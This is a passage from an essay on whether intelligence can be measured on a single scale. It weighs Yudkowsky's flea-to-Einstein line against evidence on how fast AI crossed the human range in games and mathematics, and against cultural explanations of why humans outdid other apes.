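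Altman also claimed that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential. Combined with his claim that intelligence is the logarithm of compute, this relates value directly to compute, without a unit of intelligence. If value were only exponential in intelligence, it would rise as a fixed power of compute, and in the simplest case ten times the compute would bring ten times the value. For value to be super-exponential, further tenfold increases in compute would eventually have to multiply value by larger and larger factors. Economists could test this bold prediction without agreeing on what intelligence is.

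### Conclusions that survive a change of scale

Some conclusions do not depend on the scale. Which of two systems is ahead, and the date one overtakes the other, are the same on every scale that preserves the order of minds. Ord shows that an infinity can also remain after a change of scale. In this table, one researcher uses A, some measure of intelligence, and a second uses the natural logarithm of A.

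| Growth equation for A | How A grows | How the logarithm of A grows |
|---|---|---|
| dA/dt = A | Exponentially | In a straight line |
| dA/dt = A × log A | Faster than exponentially, but always finite | Exponentially |
| dA/dt = A² | To infinity at a finite date | To infinity at the same date |

The two researchers would disagree about whether growth in the middle row was super-exponential, and neither would have made a mistake. They would agree about the infinity in the bottom row, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

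This affects some claims about an intelligence explosion more than others. The estimates of r use the efficiency of AI software, which has a natural unit because everyone would agree on what counts as half as much computing. Intelligence itself has no such unit, so the percentage growth rate in an equation for it could be rising on one reasonable scale and falling on another.

Even an infinite change on one scale is finite on a scale that has a maximum. Ord's example is the average time a system works before making a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes, this time becomes infinite, but its success rate only rises to 100%. Similarly, Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations contained an infinity at the edge of a black hole, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates rather than the black hole itself.

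METR's time horizon behaves much like the time between mistakes. If an AI system has the same 1% chance of ruining a task in every hour of work, its horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is about 69 hours. At 0.1% the horizon is about 690 hours, and at 0.01% it is about 6,900 hours, or more than three working years. At zero the horizon is infinite, though the hourly success rate has risen only from 99% to 100%.

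An infinite time horizon would therefore mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task in the benchmark, however long the task. Such a system would be extremely useful to an employer, but Ord notes that it might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity, and that another system might solve much harder problems with much less compute.

### Chollet's efficiency

Chollet rejects the idea of measuring intelligence by performance at all. He defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. For each task, the measure is roughly

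skill × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising is harder the more the problems in the final test differ from those in practice. Chollet averages the result over a chosen set of tasks, weighting each by its value.

He divides by knowledge and experience because a developer can raise a program's skill by giving it unlimited amounts of either. OpenAI trained its program Five on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2, and it beat top human players. Within days of its release to the public, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with a general ability to learn, but a machine built or trained only for chess can play well without that ability.

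Chollet's formula gives meaning to "a hundred times as intelligent". If two learners start with no relevant knowledge and every example carries the same amount of new information, one that masters a task from 10 examples is a hundred times as efficient as one that needs 1,000. The figure for a whole mind is less secure, because it depends on which tasks are included and how they are weighted, and Chollet calls it entirely subjective to value one range of tasks over another. He rejects a single absolute scale for all minds and takes the range of human tasks as his reference.

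Efficiency may also have a maximum. In 2019 Chollet saw no reason to assume that human efficiency was an upper limit. In a later post, quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he compared increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because at some point the ball is nearly spherical and further improvement is marginal. Towell takes Chollet to mean that people are already close to that point. To support this view, Towell cites scores on ARC, a set of visual puzzles Chollet designed, on which people score about 85% and AI systems scored much lower.

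That evidence is out of date, since the ARC Prize Foundation verified in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version of ARC. By Chollet's own definition, though, the score alone can't show that Claude is the more efficient learner, because its enormous training data belongs in the denominator of his formula. How close people are to the maximum remains unknown. Towell adds that a ball can be round in some directions and flat in others. According to Chollet's 2019 paper, for example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points but do worse than one of the simplest possible rules at finding the longest.

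Using efficiency to judge how far AI might surpass us has a more basic problem. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) distinguishes the rate at which a system acquires useful structure from the stock it already has. A finished model that no longer learns has an acquisition rate of zero, but it isn't unintelligent. The stock often matters more in determining who would outdo whom. An AI that needed a million times as much practice as a human chemist would still know chemistry afterward, and its developer could then copy the AI. Efficiency matters most where practice is scarce, as in a new science or a war unlike any before it.

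*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the narrower worry that Chollet's approach in practice measures aptitude for one type of abstract puzzle. Chollet says he isn't offering the one true definition of intelligence.

### Abilities that don't line up

Measuring the distance between two minds on a single scale also requires combining their abilities into one score, and even which mind is ahead can depend on how the abilities are weighted. Suppose one mind scores 9 for programming and 3 for judgement, and another scores 5 and 6. With equal weights, the first mind is ahead, by 6 to 5.5 on average. If judgement counts double, the second is ahead, by about 5.7 to 5.

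Among people this matters less, because someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* defends the general idea of intelligence by comparing it to physical strength. People with strong arms usually have strong legs too, since health, hormones and exercise affect all the muscles. Chollet makes a similar comparison with fitness but is more cautious. Even the fittest person would be helpless on Venus, and human minds may be just as specialised for the problems that people happen to face.

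The correlation may not carry over to machines. A LessWrong post, *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq*, attributes much of it to nearly all human brains having the same basic design, and finds no equivalent general factor in AI systems apart from the amount of computation. The post still argues that the case for an intelligence explosion is only slightly weaker if intelligence is a bundle of abilities. That seems right for the feedback loop, which needs improvement only in the abilities that AI research uses, but less convincing for the claim that the resulting AI would be far above humans at everything.

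Good's definition partly avoids the need for a common scale, because a machine that surpasses every person in every intellectual activity ranks above them however the activities are weighted. A scale is needed only to decide whether the machine "far" surpasses them, as his definition requires.

### What to say instead of "a thousand times smarter"

A forum comment, *Then what does "10x average adult human intelligence" mean?*, accepts that two systems can be compared by error rate, speed or cost. It objects that combining these into a single number for intelligence assumes the answer, because someone has to choose the tasks and how much each counts. "Orders of magnitude more intelligent" has the same problem unless it is shorthand for something else, such as a thousand times as many workers or odds of a thousand to one. Three comparisons come closer to what people seem to want from the phrase.

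One way to compare two minds is to find tasks that one can do and the other can't, no matter how much time or effort it puts in. This fits the intuition that no number of dogs could prove a theorem. Such tasks rank the minds without measuring the distance between them, though the ranking can be very informative. It is hard to prove, however, that a mind can't do a task. Towell argues that predicting the shapes of proteins was beyond human minds, because it means considering thousands of interacting parts at once, and that the AI program AlphaFold therefore did something people can't. But people could already determine many of those shapes by experiment, and people built AlphaFold, so a claim of this kind has to specify which tools the weaker mind may use.

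One way to compare two minds is by the time each needs for the same task. Time has a true zero, so "ten times as fast" is meaningful, but the ratio varies greatly with the task. A pocket calculator does long division faster than any person but can't plan a holiday. A list of ratios for important tasks would therefore be less misleading than an average. The list should also include cost, because a company can often finish sooner by paying to run more copies of an AI. There is no ratio for tasks the slower mind would never finish.

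Some scales do not measure speed. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil of King's College London describes a test that defines superintelligence as flawless abstraction and flawless prediction of whatever is predictable. Two systems that met this definition would score the same, even if one took a second to produce each answer and the other took a year.

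**The odds of winning a contest** are the most relevant comparison if the worry is that AI could overpower people, because they reflect speed, knowledge and judgement together. The odds depend on the rules, as with the coin toss in chess, and on what each side starts with. Go players measure a gap in skill by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. In the same way, one could measure the gap between a human team and an AI at designing a drug or running a company by how many more dollars, months or people the team would need for an even chance of winning.

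## The scale from flea to Einstein and the test of machine progress

In his lectures on the intelligence explosion, Eliezer Yudkowsky often draws a horizontal line with minds marked along it. A mouse and a chimpanzee are near the left end, and a flea would go to the left of the mouse. A little to the right of the chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Albert Einstein are marked almost at the same point. The rest of the line, to their right, is empty. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he explains that people deal socially only with other people, so they mistake the range from the village idiot to Einstein for the whole scale.

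The spacing matters because it could determine how much warning people get. In *Superintelligence FAQ*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a slow scenario in which AI matches an average person in 2070 and Einstein in 2120. For those fifty years, some people would still be smarter than the machines and could work with them, test them and reprogram them. His later Slate Star Codex essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives a timetable that would fit Yudkowsky's line, in which AI might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

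### Hofstadter's objection

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless. He attributed the disagreement to science fiction, where he had encountered the "Jupiter brain", a thinking machine the size of a planet, at age twelve. Compared with such a machine, Einstein and the village idiot look alike. But Yudkowsky admits that reasoning from fiction is a fallacy, and he doesn't report any reasons Hofstadter gave.

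The researcher Anna Salamon suggested a reason in the comments on Overcoming Bias, a blog that carried the essay. Distance on the line could stand for the effort it takes to design a mind, or for what the mind can accomplish. People are close together if distance measures design effort, because the genetic differences between chimpanzees and humans took far longer to evolve than those between one human and another. The spacing is less obvious if distance measures accomplishments, such as inventing new technology. Another reader argued that Einstein and the village idiot share the abilities people use without effort, like speaking a language or guessing what others want, but may differ enormously in deliberate reasoning.

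Yudkowsky called Salamon's point fair but doubted that the two scales would diverge much. He replied that anyone can put Einstein far to the right by counting how often each mind has invented general relativity. Accomplishments also depend on circumstances. If one of two identical Einsteins were in a lunatic asylum while the other did physics, the second would look much more intelligent by their accomplishments. Yudkowsky reasonably wanted the line to show whatever in a mind produces accomplishments. Nobody has a unit for that, so the spacing in the drawing rests on his intuition, which differs from Hofstadter's.

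A forecaster needs to know how much work engineers must do to get AI from the village idiot to Einstein, because the time it takes depends on that. Neither of Salamon's scales quite measures this work, which may have little to do with the work evolution did or with what Einstein achieved.

### Three claims in one drawing

People have used the drawing to support three claims:

1. Human brains differ little from one another in design.
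2. Machines will therefore cross the human range quickly.
3. There is a great deal of room above Einstein.

Each of these claims could be true and the next one false. Few people dispute the claim about design. Yudkowsky supports it by noting that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. A reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that mice have them too, so a list of shared parts would also put the mouse next to Einstein. The genetic comparison is better evidence.

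In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, written for AI Impacts, Katja Grace (2015) accepts that human brains are very similar but denies that this tells us how fast machines will cross the human range. She suggests that clever people may be better-made copies of the same design. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look basically the same, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move because of a fault such as a broken fuel tank. A mechanic could repair a slow one in an afternoon, because nearly all the work of designing a fast car has already gone into it, but an inventor whose first home-made car has just reached two miles an hour might be two centuries away from a rocket car.

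Harmful mutations may impair brains as the broken fuel tank impairs the car. New ones appear in every generation, and natural selection gradually removes them. People would therefore vary in intelligence no matter how hard it was to design a better brain, so we can infer little about that difficulty from the variation. Grace allows an exception if the harm from a typical mutation happens to be closely related to the difficulty of a typical design step. She claims only that mutations might explain most of the variation.

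Grace also points out that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one. AI passed the level of a dead human years ago, but this was not a sign that it was about to pass a living one. A reader objected that dead brains lack electrical activity, which matters more than anything else. Grace replied that this was her point, since clever brains may also differ from less clever ones in important ways that a structural comparison misses.

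The same reader asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of a design they already have. Grace doubted it, because a large research effort would be unlikely to have a good design but only broken versions of it. This seems the weakest part of her case. Software can run for years with serious inefficiencies that nobody has fixed. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, geohot (2026) calls the potential of much better software on current hardware a "powder keg". If that is right, some of today's AI may be closer to the car with the broken fuel tank than Grace expected.

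### Room above Einstein

We can't infer how much room there is above the human range from how quickly machines cross it. They could go from the village idiot to Einstein in a day and then stop improving, for instance because they had learned everything they knew from people. By contrast, computers took about half a century to go from beginner to champion at chess, and then kept improving.

The arguments that there is room above human intelligence are mostly about the limits of brains. *Plenty of Room Above Us* describes human ability as an accidental marker, set by limits such as how slowly neurons fire and how large a skull can pass through a birth canal. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, estimates how much the slowness of neurons matters. A transistor can switch about ten million times in the time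 one neural spike takes. Even if imitating the effect of a spike took a thousand switches in a row, a digital brain could think human-style thoughts 10,000 times as fast as a person. This is a good argument that minds could be faster than ours, but Yudkowsky's line is about the quality of thinking.

The room for improvement above human level also depends on the task. In draughts, AI Impacts dates superhuman play to 1994 and perfect play to 2007, after which no further improvement was possible. Such limits create a technical problem for Good's definition, which *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) takes to mean that a superintelligent machine far surpasses every human in every intellectual domain. A careful adult never loses at noughts and crosses, so if that counts as a domain, no machine could be superintelligent. This wouldn't reassure anyone worried about superintelligence,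 so the claim about room above human level has to concern abilities that matter, each of which may have its own ceiling.

### How long machines took to cross the human range in games

Games provide the longest records of machines passing through the human range. AI Impacts divides the histories of three games into periods in *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (all 2020).

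| Game | Years from first attempt to human beginner | Years from beginner to superhuman | Years from superhuman to best play by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | About 4 | About 38 | 13, ending in perfect play |
| Chess | About 0 | About 49 | About 11 |
| Go | At most 19 | More than 30 | 3 |

In each game, machines spent most of their history between the level of a human beginner and that of the champion. If distances on Yudkowsky's line predicted how long progress takes, machines would have spent most of that time below the beginners and then passed all human players almost at once.

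Chess ratings suggest that the human range is wide. AI Impacts puts a beginner at around 800 and the highest rating any person has reached at 2,882. That gap means odds of about 160,000 to 1 in the champion's favour. Programs took decades to climb this range. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the top program on a Swedish rating list scored 1,631 in 1984, and the top program of 2005 had passed the best humans. If passing them took a rating of about 2,900, programs gained an average of 60 points a year.

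AI crossed the range of human skill faster in some other tasks. AI Impacts (2020) reports that AI took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft, and only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at classifying the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection. The ImageNet range is presumably much narrower than the one from beginner to champion.

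These cases may not be typical. A reader of Slate Star Codex remarked that people hold contests only when both sides have a chance, so nobody makes a person compete with a computer at calculating a spreadsheet. A list of famous contests therefore leaves out abilities such as arithmetic, in which machines overtook people very quickly.

The result also depends on the level of play from which one starts measuring. Alexander had once used Go as evidence for Yudkowsky's view. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it a head start of 11 stones. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, but in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Programs went from below the professionals to the top in six months, but took more than thirty years to cover the whole range from beginner to champion.

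The speed of progress also depends on the algorithm. Another reader explained that old chess programs looked at every possible sequence of moves up to a certain depth. If each position allows 30 moves, looking one move further ahead takes 30 times as much computing, which would take about ten years to achieve if computers doubled in speed every two years. The reader thought AlphaGo improved in a leap because it wasted far less time on terrible moves. If this is right, chess took decades partly because the algorithm was inefficient, and a better one might cross an equally wide range of ability in much less time.

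### Alexander's attempts to explain the conflict

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument very convincing, and then found Grace's data convincing too. In his essay, he tries several ways to reconcile them but doesn't settle on one.

He starts with Grace's theory about mutations, which can explain why people differ but, he thinks, doesn't solve the main puzzle. The gap between a mouse and an average person still looks immeasurably larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein, so he would expect machines to take much longer to cross the first.

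Perhaps people use very little of their brainpower for chess. Alexander imagines a child whose parents have locked her gaming computer to run only Minecraft, a game about building things out of blocks. She needs a calculator, so she builds one inside the game, and it manages a couple of operations a second on a machine capable of billions. A poor chess player may be using a powerful brain in a similarly roundabout way, while a master has found a more direct one. The human range would then be wide at chess but narrow at anything brains evolved to do. Alexander's counterexample was driving. It relies on recognising objects and coordinating movement, which brains evolved to do, yet in 2017 he had the impression that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

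Judging by those cars, a machine might also be far above people in some respects and far below in others. The cars had faster reflexes than any driver and never got lost, but they coped badly with ice or animals running into the road. Their average ability might stay within the human range for years, even though they would not resemble any human driver. Alexander did not doubt that this happens, but he was surprised that the average would fall within the human range so often.

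With his last idea, he in effect agrees with Hofstadter. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on a scale for all animals, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI starting from zero and gaining four points a year would pass the chimpanzee after five years, the village idiot after twelve and a half, and Einstein after fifty. It would spend three-quarters of those fifty years within the human range, much as the game programs did.

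Alexander made these numbers up, and the closest real measure he could find fits either drawing. The encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2).

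A wide human range would give people more warning, but Alexander also found it alarming. If evolution produced such a wide range so quickly, adding more intelligence may be easy once a mind has reached a certain level. He compared this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but is easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen. Anyone who explains the slow progress in chess by moving Einstein far to the right may therefore have to expect faster progress later. Alexander noted that AI had not yet followed this pattern, since each improvement to a chess program or a self-driving car took a lot of work.

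### Yudkowsky's admission

Language models are a better test than game programs because one model can attempt many kinds of intellectual work. In 2025, an X user wrote that the biggest lesson of the previous few years was that the drawing was completely wrong about the gap between the village idiot and Einstein. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the gap, at least partly out of "youthful idealism".

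In his defense, he also wrote that the time spent in the gap so far was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models released in 2024. He added that he had won a clear bet his peers had made against him on the subject, over when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Seven per cent of 75 years is a little over five years. Game programs spent a far larger share of the time between the first program and the first superhuman one in the human range: about 90% in draughts, at least 61% in Go and practically all of it in chess. On this measure, the drawing looks much better for language models than for games. But the game programs had finished crossing the range when AI Impacts measured them, and the language models of 2025 had not, so their share was bound to grow.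 The 75 years also include several decades before anyone had built a large language model. GPT-2 came out in 2019, so five years would be most of the history of models of that kind.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who once worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had long considered the drawing the most obvious case of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being badly wrong about AI. He remembered the claim as much stronger, that AI would go from being almost useless for intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. Alexander's timetable allowed one day for the step from an average person to Einstein, and five years is more than 1,800 times as long. In 2008 Yudkowsky had predicted a rise in AI capability over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". But he said it would happen at "some point" in the development of AI,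 so it could still be to come.

Other people in the discussion were puzzled that anyone thought language models had refuted the drawing. They had understood it to be about how much room there is above Einstein, and slow progress below Einstein has no bearing on that. Shlegeris decided they were right and he had been sloppy. Yudkowsky then told him he had nothing to take back, because the admission had been about how long the crossing takes. The participants could have avoided most of this confusion by separating the claim about speed from the claim about room.

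Some defenders think the slow crossing is specific to language models. These models first learn to imitate human text, which quickly brings them to roughly the level of the writers. No similar collection of text by superhuman minds exists, so getting further requires new methods and progress slows down. An AI that learned in some other way might still cross the human range quickly. But the measured trends don't show this slowdown. METR's time horizon, for example, has grown at least as fast since GPT-4 as it did before.

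Another explanation is that language models make up for modest intelligence with enormous knowledge. A person improves much more from a thousand games of chess than a program does. If knowledge is a slow substitute for intelligence, models would move through the human range slowly even if a small change in brain design separates a fool from a genius. geohot also notes that a brain gets far less data than a model, but takes this as a sign that AI could still become much better at learning.

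### What AI could do by late 2026

Recent AI progress looks more like Yudkowsky's drawing in mathematics than in any other subject. The best AI score on Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard, research-level problems, was about 5% when the test came out in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the technology site QbitAI. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had corrected the problems in between.

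The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, recalls that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By his account, a model has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours. Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* reports that in July 2026 another model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, lists a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, among one week's news in November, but urges caution about such claims. Even without that proof, AI went from unreliable at school arithmetic to useful in research mathematics in about three years, far faster than chess programs went from beginner to champion.

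Results on unfamiliar problems are more mixed. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard supporting software, still behind people, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory of the task.

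Weaknesses have also disappeared quickly. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* describes asking Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, for exactly 269 words and getting 401. The same model could write computer programs and use dozens of languages, yet it was bad at Pokémon, a video game for children. By the end of November 2026, geohot, an experienced programmer, reported that models had beaten one of the Pokémon games. He added that one model now often writes better small blocks of code than he does, and that another is better than he is at programming graphics chips.

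AI still trailed people in other ways. According to Noahpinion's summary of OpenAI data, AI could automate only short chunks of AI research. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. In June 2026, Nautilus reported that some newer language models did worse than older ones on Hector Zenil's test of abstraction and prediction. Yet an amateur had recently used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old mathematical problem. The newer models may have lost some general ability, or the test may measure something of little use in mathematics.

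Employment figures are poor evidence of what AI can do. Noahpinion notes that few people expected AI to threaten mathematicians before truck drivers, and that long-distance trucking in the United States employs slightly more people than it did a decade ago. But regulations, costs and the supply of vehicles also affect how many drivers companies hire, so the figure doesn't show how well AI can drive.

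### Whether one line can hold both people and machines

A model that can write programs but can't count words has no clear place on Yudkowsky's line, because its position depends on how much weight each ability is given. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* concludes that people should stop drawing humans and AI on the same line.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion. It adds that if AI's abilities don't follow the same pattern as ours, even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious. Such a failure doesn't by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. The 401-word text was therefore weaker evidence against Gemini than the same mistake would have been against a person.

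Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* (2026) replies that human abilities are uneven too. It claims that chimpanzees have better working memory than people and that rabbits are much better at distinguishing sounds. Nobody concludes from this that people aren't intelligent, and people took over the planet anyway. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI must beat us at everything before it can be dangerous. But it doesn't show that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale from flea to Einstein, and AI may be weak in abilities that matter more than hearing.

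Yudkowsky's case doesn't depend on intelligence being a single line either. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says it isn't, but maintains that there are levels AI hasn't reached. There can be such levels for each ability separately.

Treating the abilities separately also explains how AI could cross the human range quickly in each one but slowly overall. Suppose there are ten abilities, and machines take only two years to get from the village idiot to Einstein in each, but enter the human range in a new one every three years. They would reach the last ability 27 years after the first, and so take 29 years to pass people at everything. Someone who followed a single ability would see a jump much like the one in mathematics, even though progress across all ten would be gradual and take decades.

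## Why humans outdid other apes

The gap between chimpanzees and humans is the closest precedent for a decisive gap in intelligence. The two lines split a few million years ago, a short time in evolutionary terms, and chimpanzees now survive only where people leave them enough forest. The implications for AI depend on why humans pulled ahead. If it was because each human had a better brain, a machine more intelligent than us might pull ahead of us too, but if it was because many people pooled what they learned over many generations, one very clever machine might not get far on its own.

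### The argument from better brains

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that humans outdid other apes because of their brains. His subject is "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction sustained itself, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because a few neutrons were delayed. With the same average and no delayed neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

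Enrico Fermi could predict when his nuclear reaction would sustain itself because he understood uranium atoms. Nobody understands minds that well, so Yudkowsky looks for evidence in evolution. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but the same process of mutation and selection produced both, with no fundamentally new methods for humans. He argues that evolution should have slowed down if brains got much harder to improve as they got better, and he sees no sign that it did. Unlike evolution, an AI that improved its own mind would also become better at making improvements, so its progress should accelerate.

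Part of his evidence comes from the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's supply. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favor the lower energy use, and brains would shrink. But our ancestors' brains grew, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, for instance, people may use so much more light that they spend more on it than before.

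Yudkowsky also uses the mathematics of selection. If a mutation increases its bearer's expected number of offspring by a fraction s, then in a population of N

chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2s

generations this takes ≈ 2 ln(N) ÷ s

The table applies these formulas to a population of 500,000, with 20 years to a generation.

| Advantage (s) | Chance of spreading to everyone | Generations | Years |
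|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 17,500 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 | 175,000 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 | 1.75 million |

Several mutations can spread at the same time, but a mutation that depends on another can't spread until the other has. If improvements to the brain had become a hundred times less valuable, its evolution would have nearly stopped. Few improvements would have spread, and each of those would have taken about as long as the whole period from *Homo erectus*, an early human species, to us.

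Luck could have distorted this record, a problem Shulman and Bostrom raised for Chalmers's argument from evolution. Yudkowsky imagines many people who each have five hours to open five locks, when every lock takes longer than that on average. The few who succeed tend to have spent about equal time on each lock, whether that lock normally takes ten hours or a hundred. The last few million years are far too small a share of the history of life to match the time spent on one of these locks, so the step from ape to human probably didn't need extraordinary luck.

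### What the fossils leave open

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky's. He admits that the growth of the brain provides almost no numbers for the returns. Most of the difference between the two species probably comes from how their brains work, because evolution can change the size of an organ quickly and would have produced human intelligence much sooner if size were enough. Among living people, brain size correlates with IQ at only about 0.3. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do.

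Selection for intelligence also probably increased. As our ancestors did more with their brains, competition among them depended more on brains and less on teeth or muscle. Progress could then have kept its pace because selection was stronger, even though each unit of selection achieved less. Yudkowsky replies that the formulas limit how far the returns could have fallen. He is right about returns in offspring, but returns in intelligence are different. If everyone wanted to mate with whoever seemed slightly cleverer, a mutation with a tiny effect on thinking could still spread quickly. He accepts this exception, and nobody knows how large it is.

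Size alone probably explains neither the gap between humans and other apes nor the progress of neural networks. By one count, humans have about three times as many synapses, the connections between neurons, as chimpanzees. Training a network three times as large on three times as much data takes about nine times as much compute, and effective compute has been growing roughly tenfold a year. If size explained most of the gap, developers would therefore repeat the step from ape to human about once a year. They have already tripled the size of their models several times without a jump of that kind (GPT-3 was more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2).

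### The argument from culture

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues instead that people dominate the planet because they copy one another, and so inherit tools, recipes and customs that no single person could have invented. One of his examples is Sir John Franklin's expedition to the Canadian Arctic in the 1840s. Its men died of hunger, cold and disease in a region where Inuit had lived for generations. They had the same kind of brain as the Inuit but had never learned how to hunt seals through the ice.

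For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same set of cognitive tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tests included following a hidden reward as cups moved, judging which of two amounts was larger, and choosing a tool. The social tests included copying a solution that someone had demonstrated and using a pointing gesture to find a reward. On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68%, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tests, the children averaged about 74% and both kinds of ape about 35%.

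This is good evidence that humans are unusually well equipped to learn from others before they are unusually good at much else. It is weaker evidence about adults, because many of the apes were fully grown, while the children had years of mental development ahead of them. A ten-year-old would have beaten the chimpanzees on the physical tests too. But a ten-year-old has also had years of teaching, so testing older children wouldn't show whether their advantage came from their brains or their culture. The experimenters were all human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage on the social tests.

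Brains still matter, because the ability to learn from others depends on them. Chimpanzees that grow up with people don't learn to talk as children do. But if Henrich's account is right, a modest change to the brain may have produced an enormous gain by making it possible for knowledge to accumulate, and a further change of the same size might produce much less.

Yudkowsky raises this objection himself, suggesting that going from no accumulation of knowledge to 1% of the possible maximum might multiply a civilisation's power far more than going from 1% to 99%. In that case, humans have already made the largest gain. He replies that the printing press came long after speech and writing and still seems to have brought huge gains, which it shouldn't have if people had already crossed the only threshold that mattered. He is willing to believe that humans have crossed some thresholds, but very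 sceptical that they have crossed them all. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about what is likely, not evidence that another such gain exists.

### Hanson, Chollet and the improvement of civilisation

In 2008, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about what these precedents mean for AI. Hanson expected progress to come from many innovations that spread through the whole economy, with no single AI contributing more than a tiny part. He still expected rapid change, and thought the world economy might come to double in between a month and a year. Yudkowsky thought one project could improve its AI so quickly that it left everyone else behind.

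They disagree mainly about whether improvements spread. Yudkowsky points out that China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, because China could easily adopt knowledge that other countries already had. Chimpanzees couldn't adopt our ancestors' genes, so they fell further behind. An AI project could pull ahead in the same way if its methods stayed secret or worked only in its own system. So far the important methods have spread. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and rival companies built their language models with it. But leading companies now publish much less about how they train their models, which makes Yudkowsky's case somewhat more plausible than it was then.

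Hanson also expected the first human-level AI to be a computer copy of a human brain. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by Scott Alexander, notes that this now looks less likely because machine learning has advanced much faster. The argument about sharing doesn't depend on that prediction, since companies can copy a training method as easily as they could copy a brain scan.

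Chollet took the cultural view further in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that human intelligence is mostly outside the brain, in books, tools, mathematics and institutions, and that a smart person raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". He added that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. In his view, civilisation has been improving itself for thousands of years at a linear pace. He expects it to eventually build an AI more intelligent than a person, but he thinks that AI will be no more able than a person to build a better one by itself. This is the objection to Good's comparison between a machine and one individual, now supported by a theory of intelligence.

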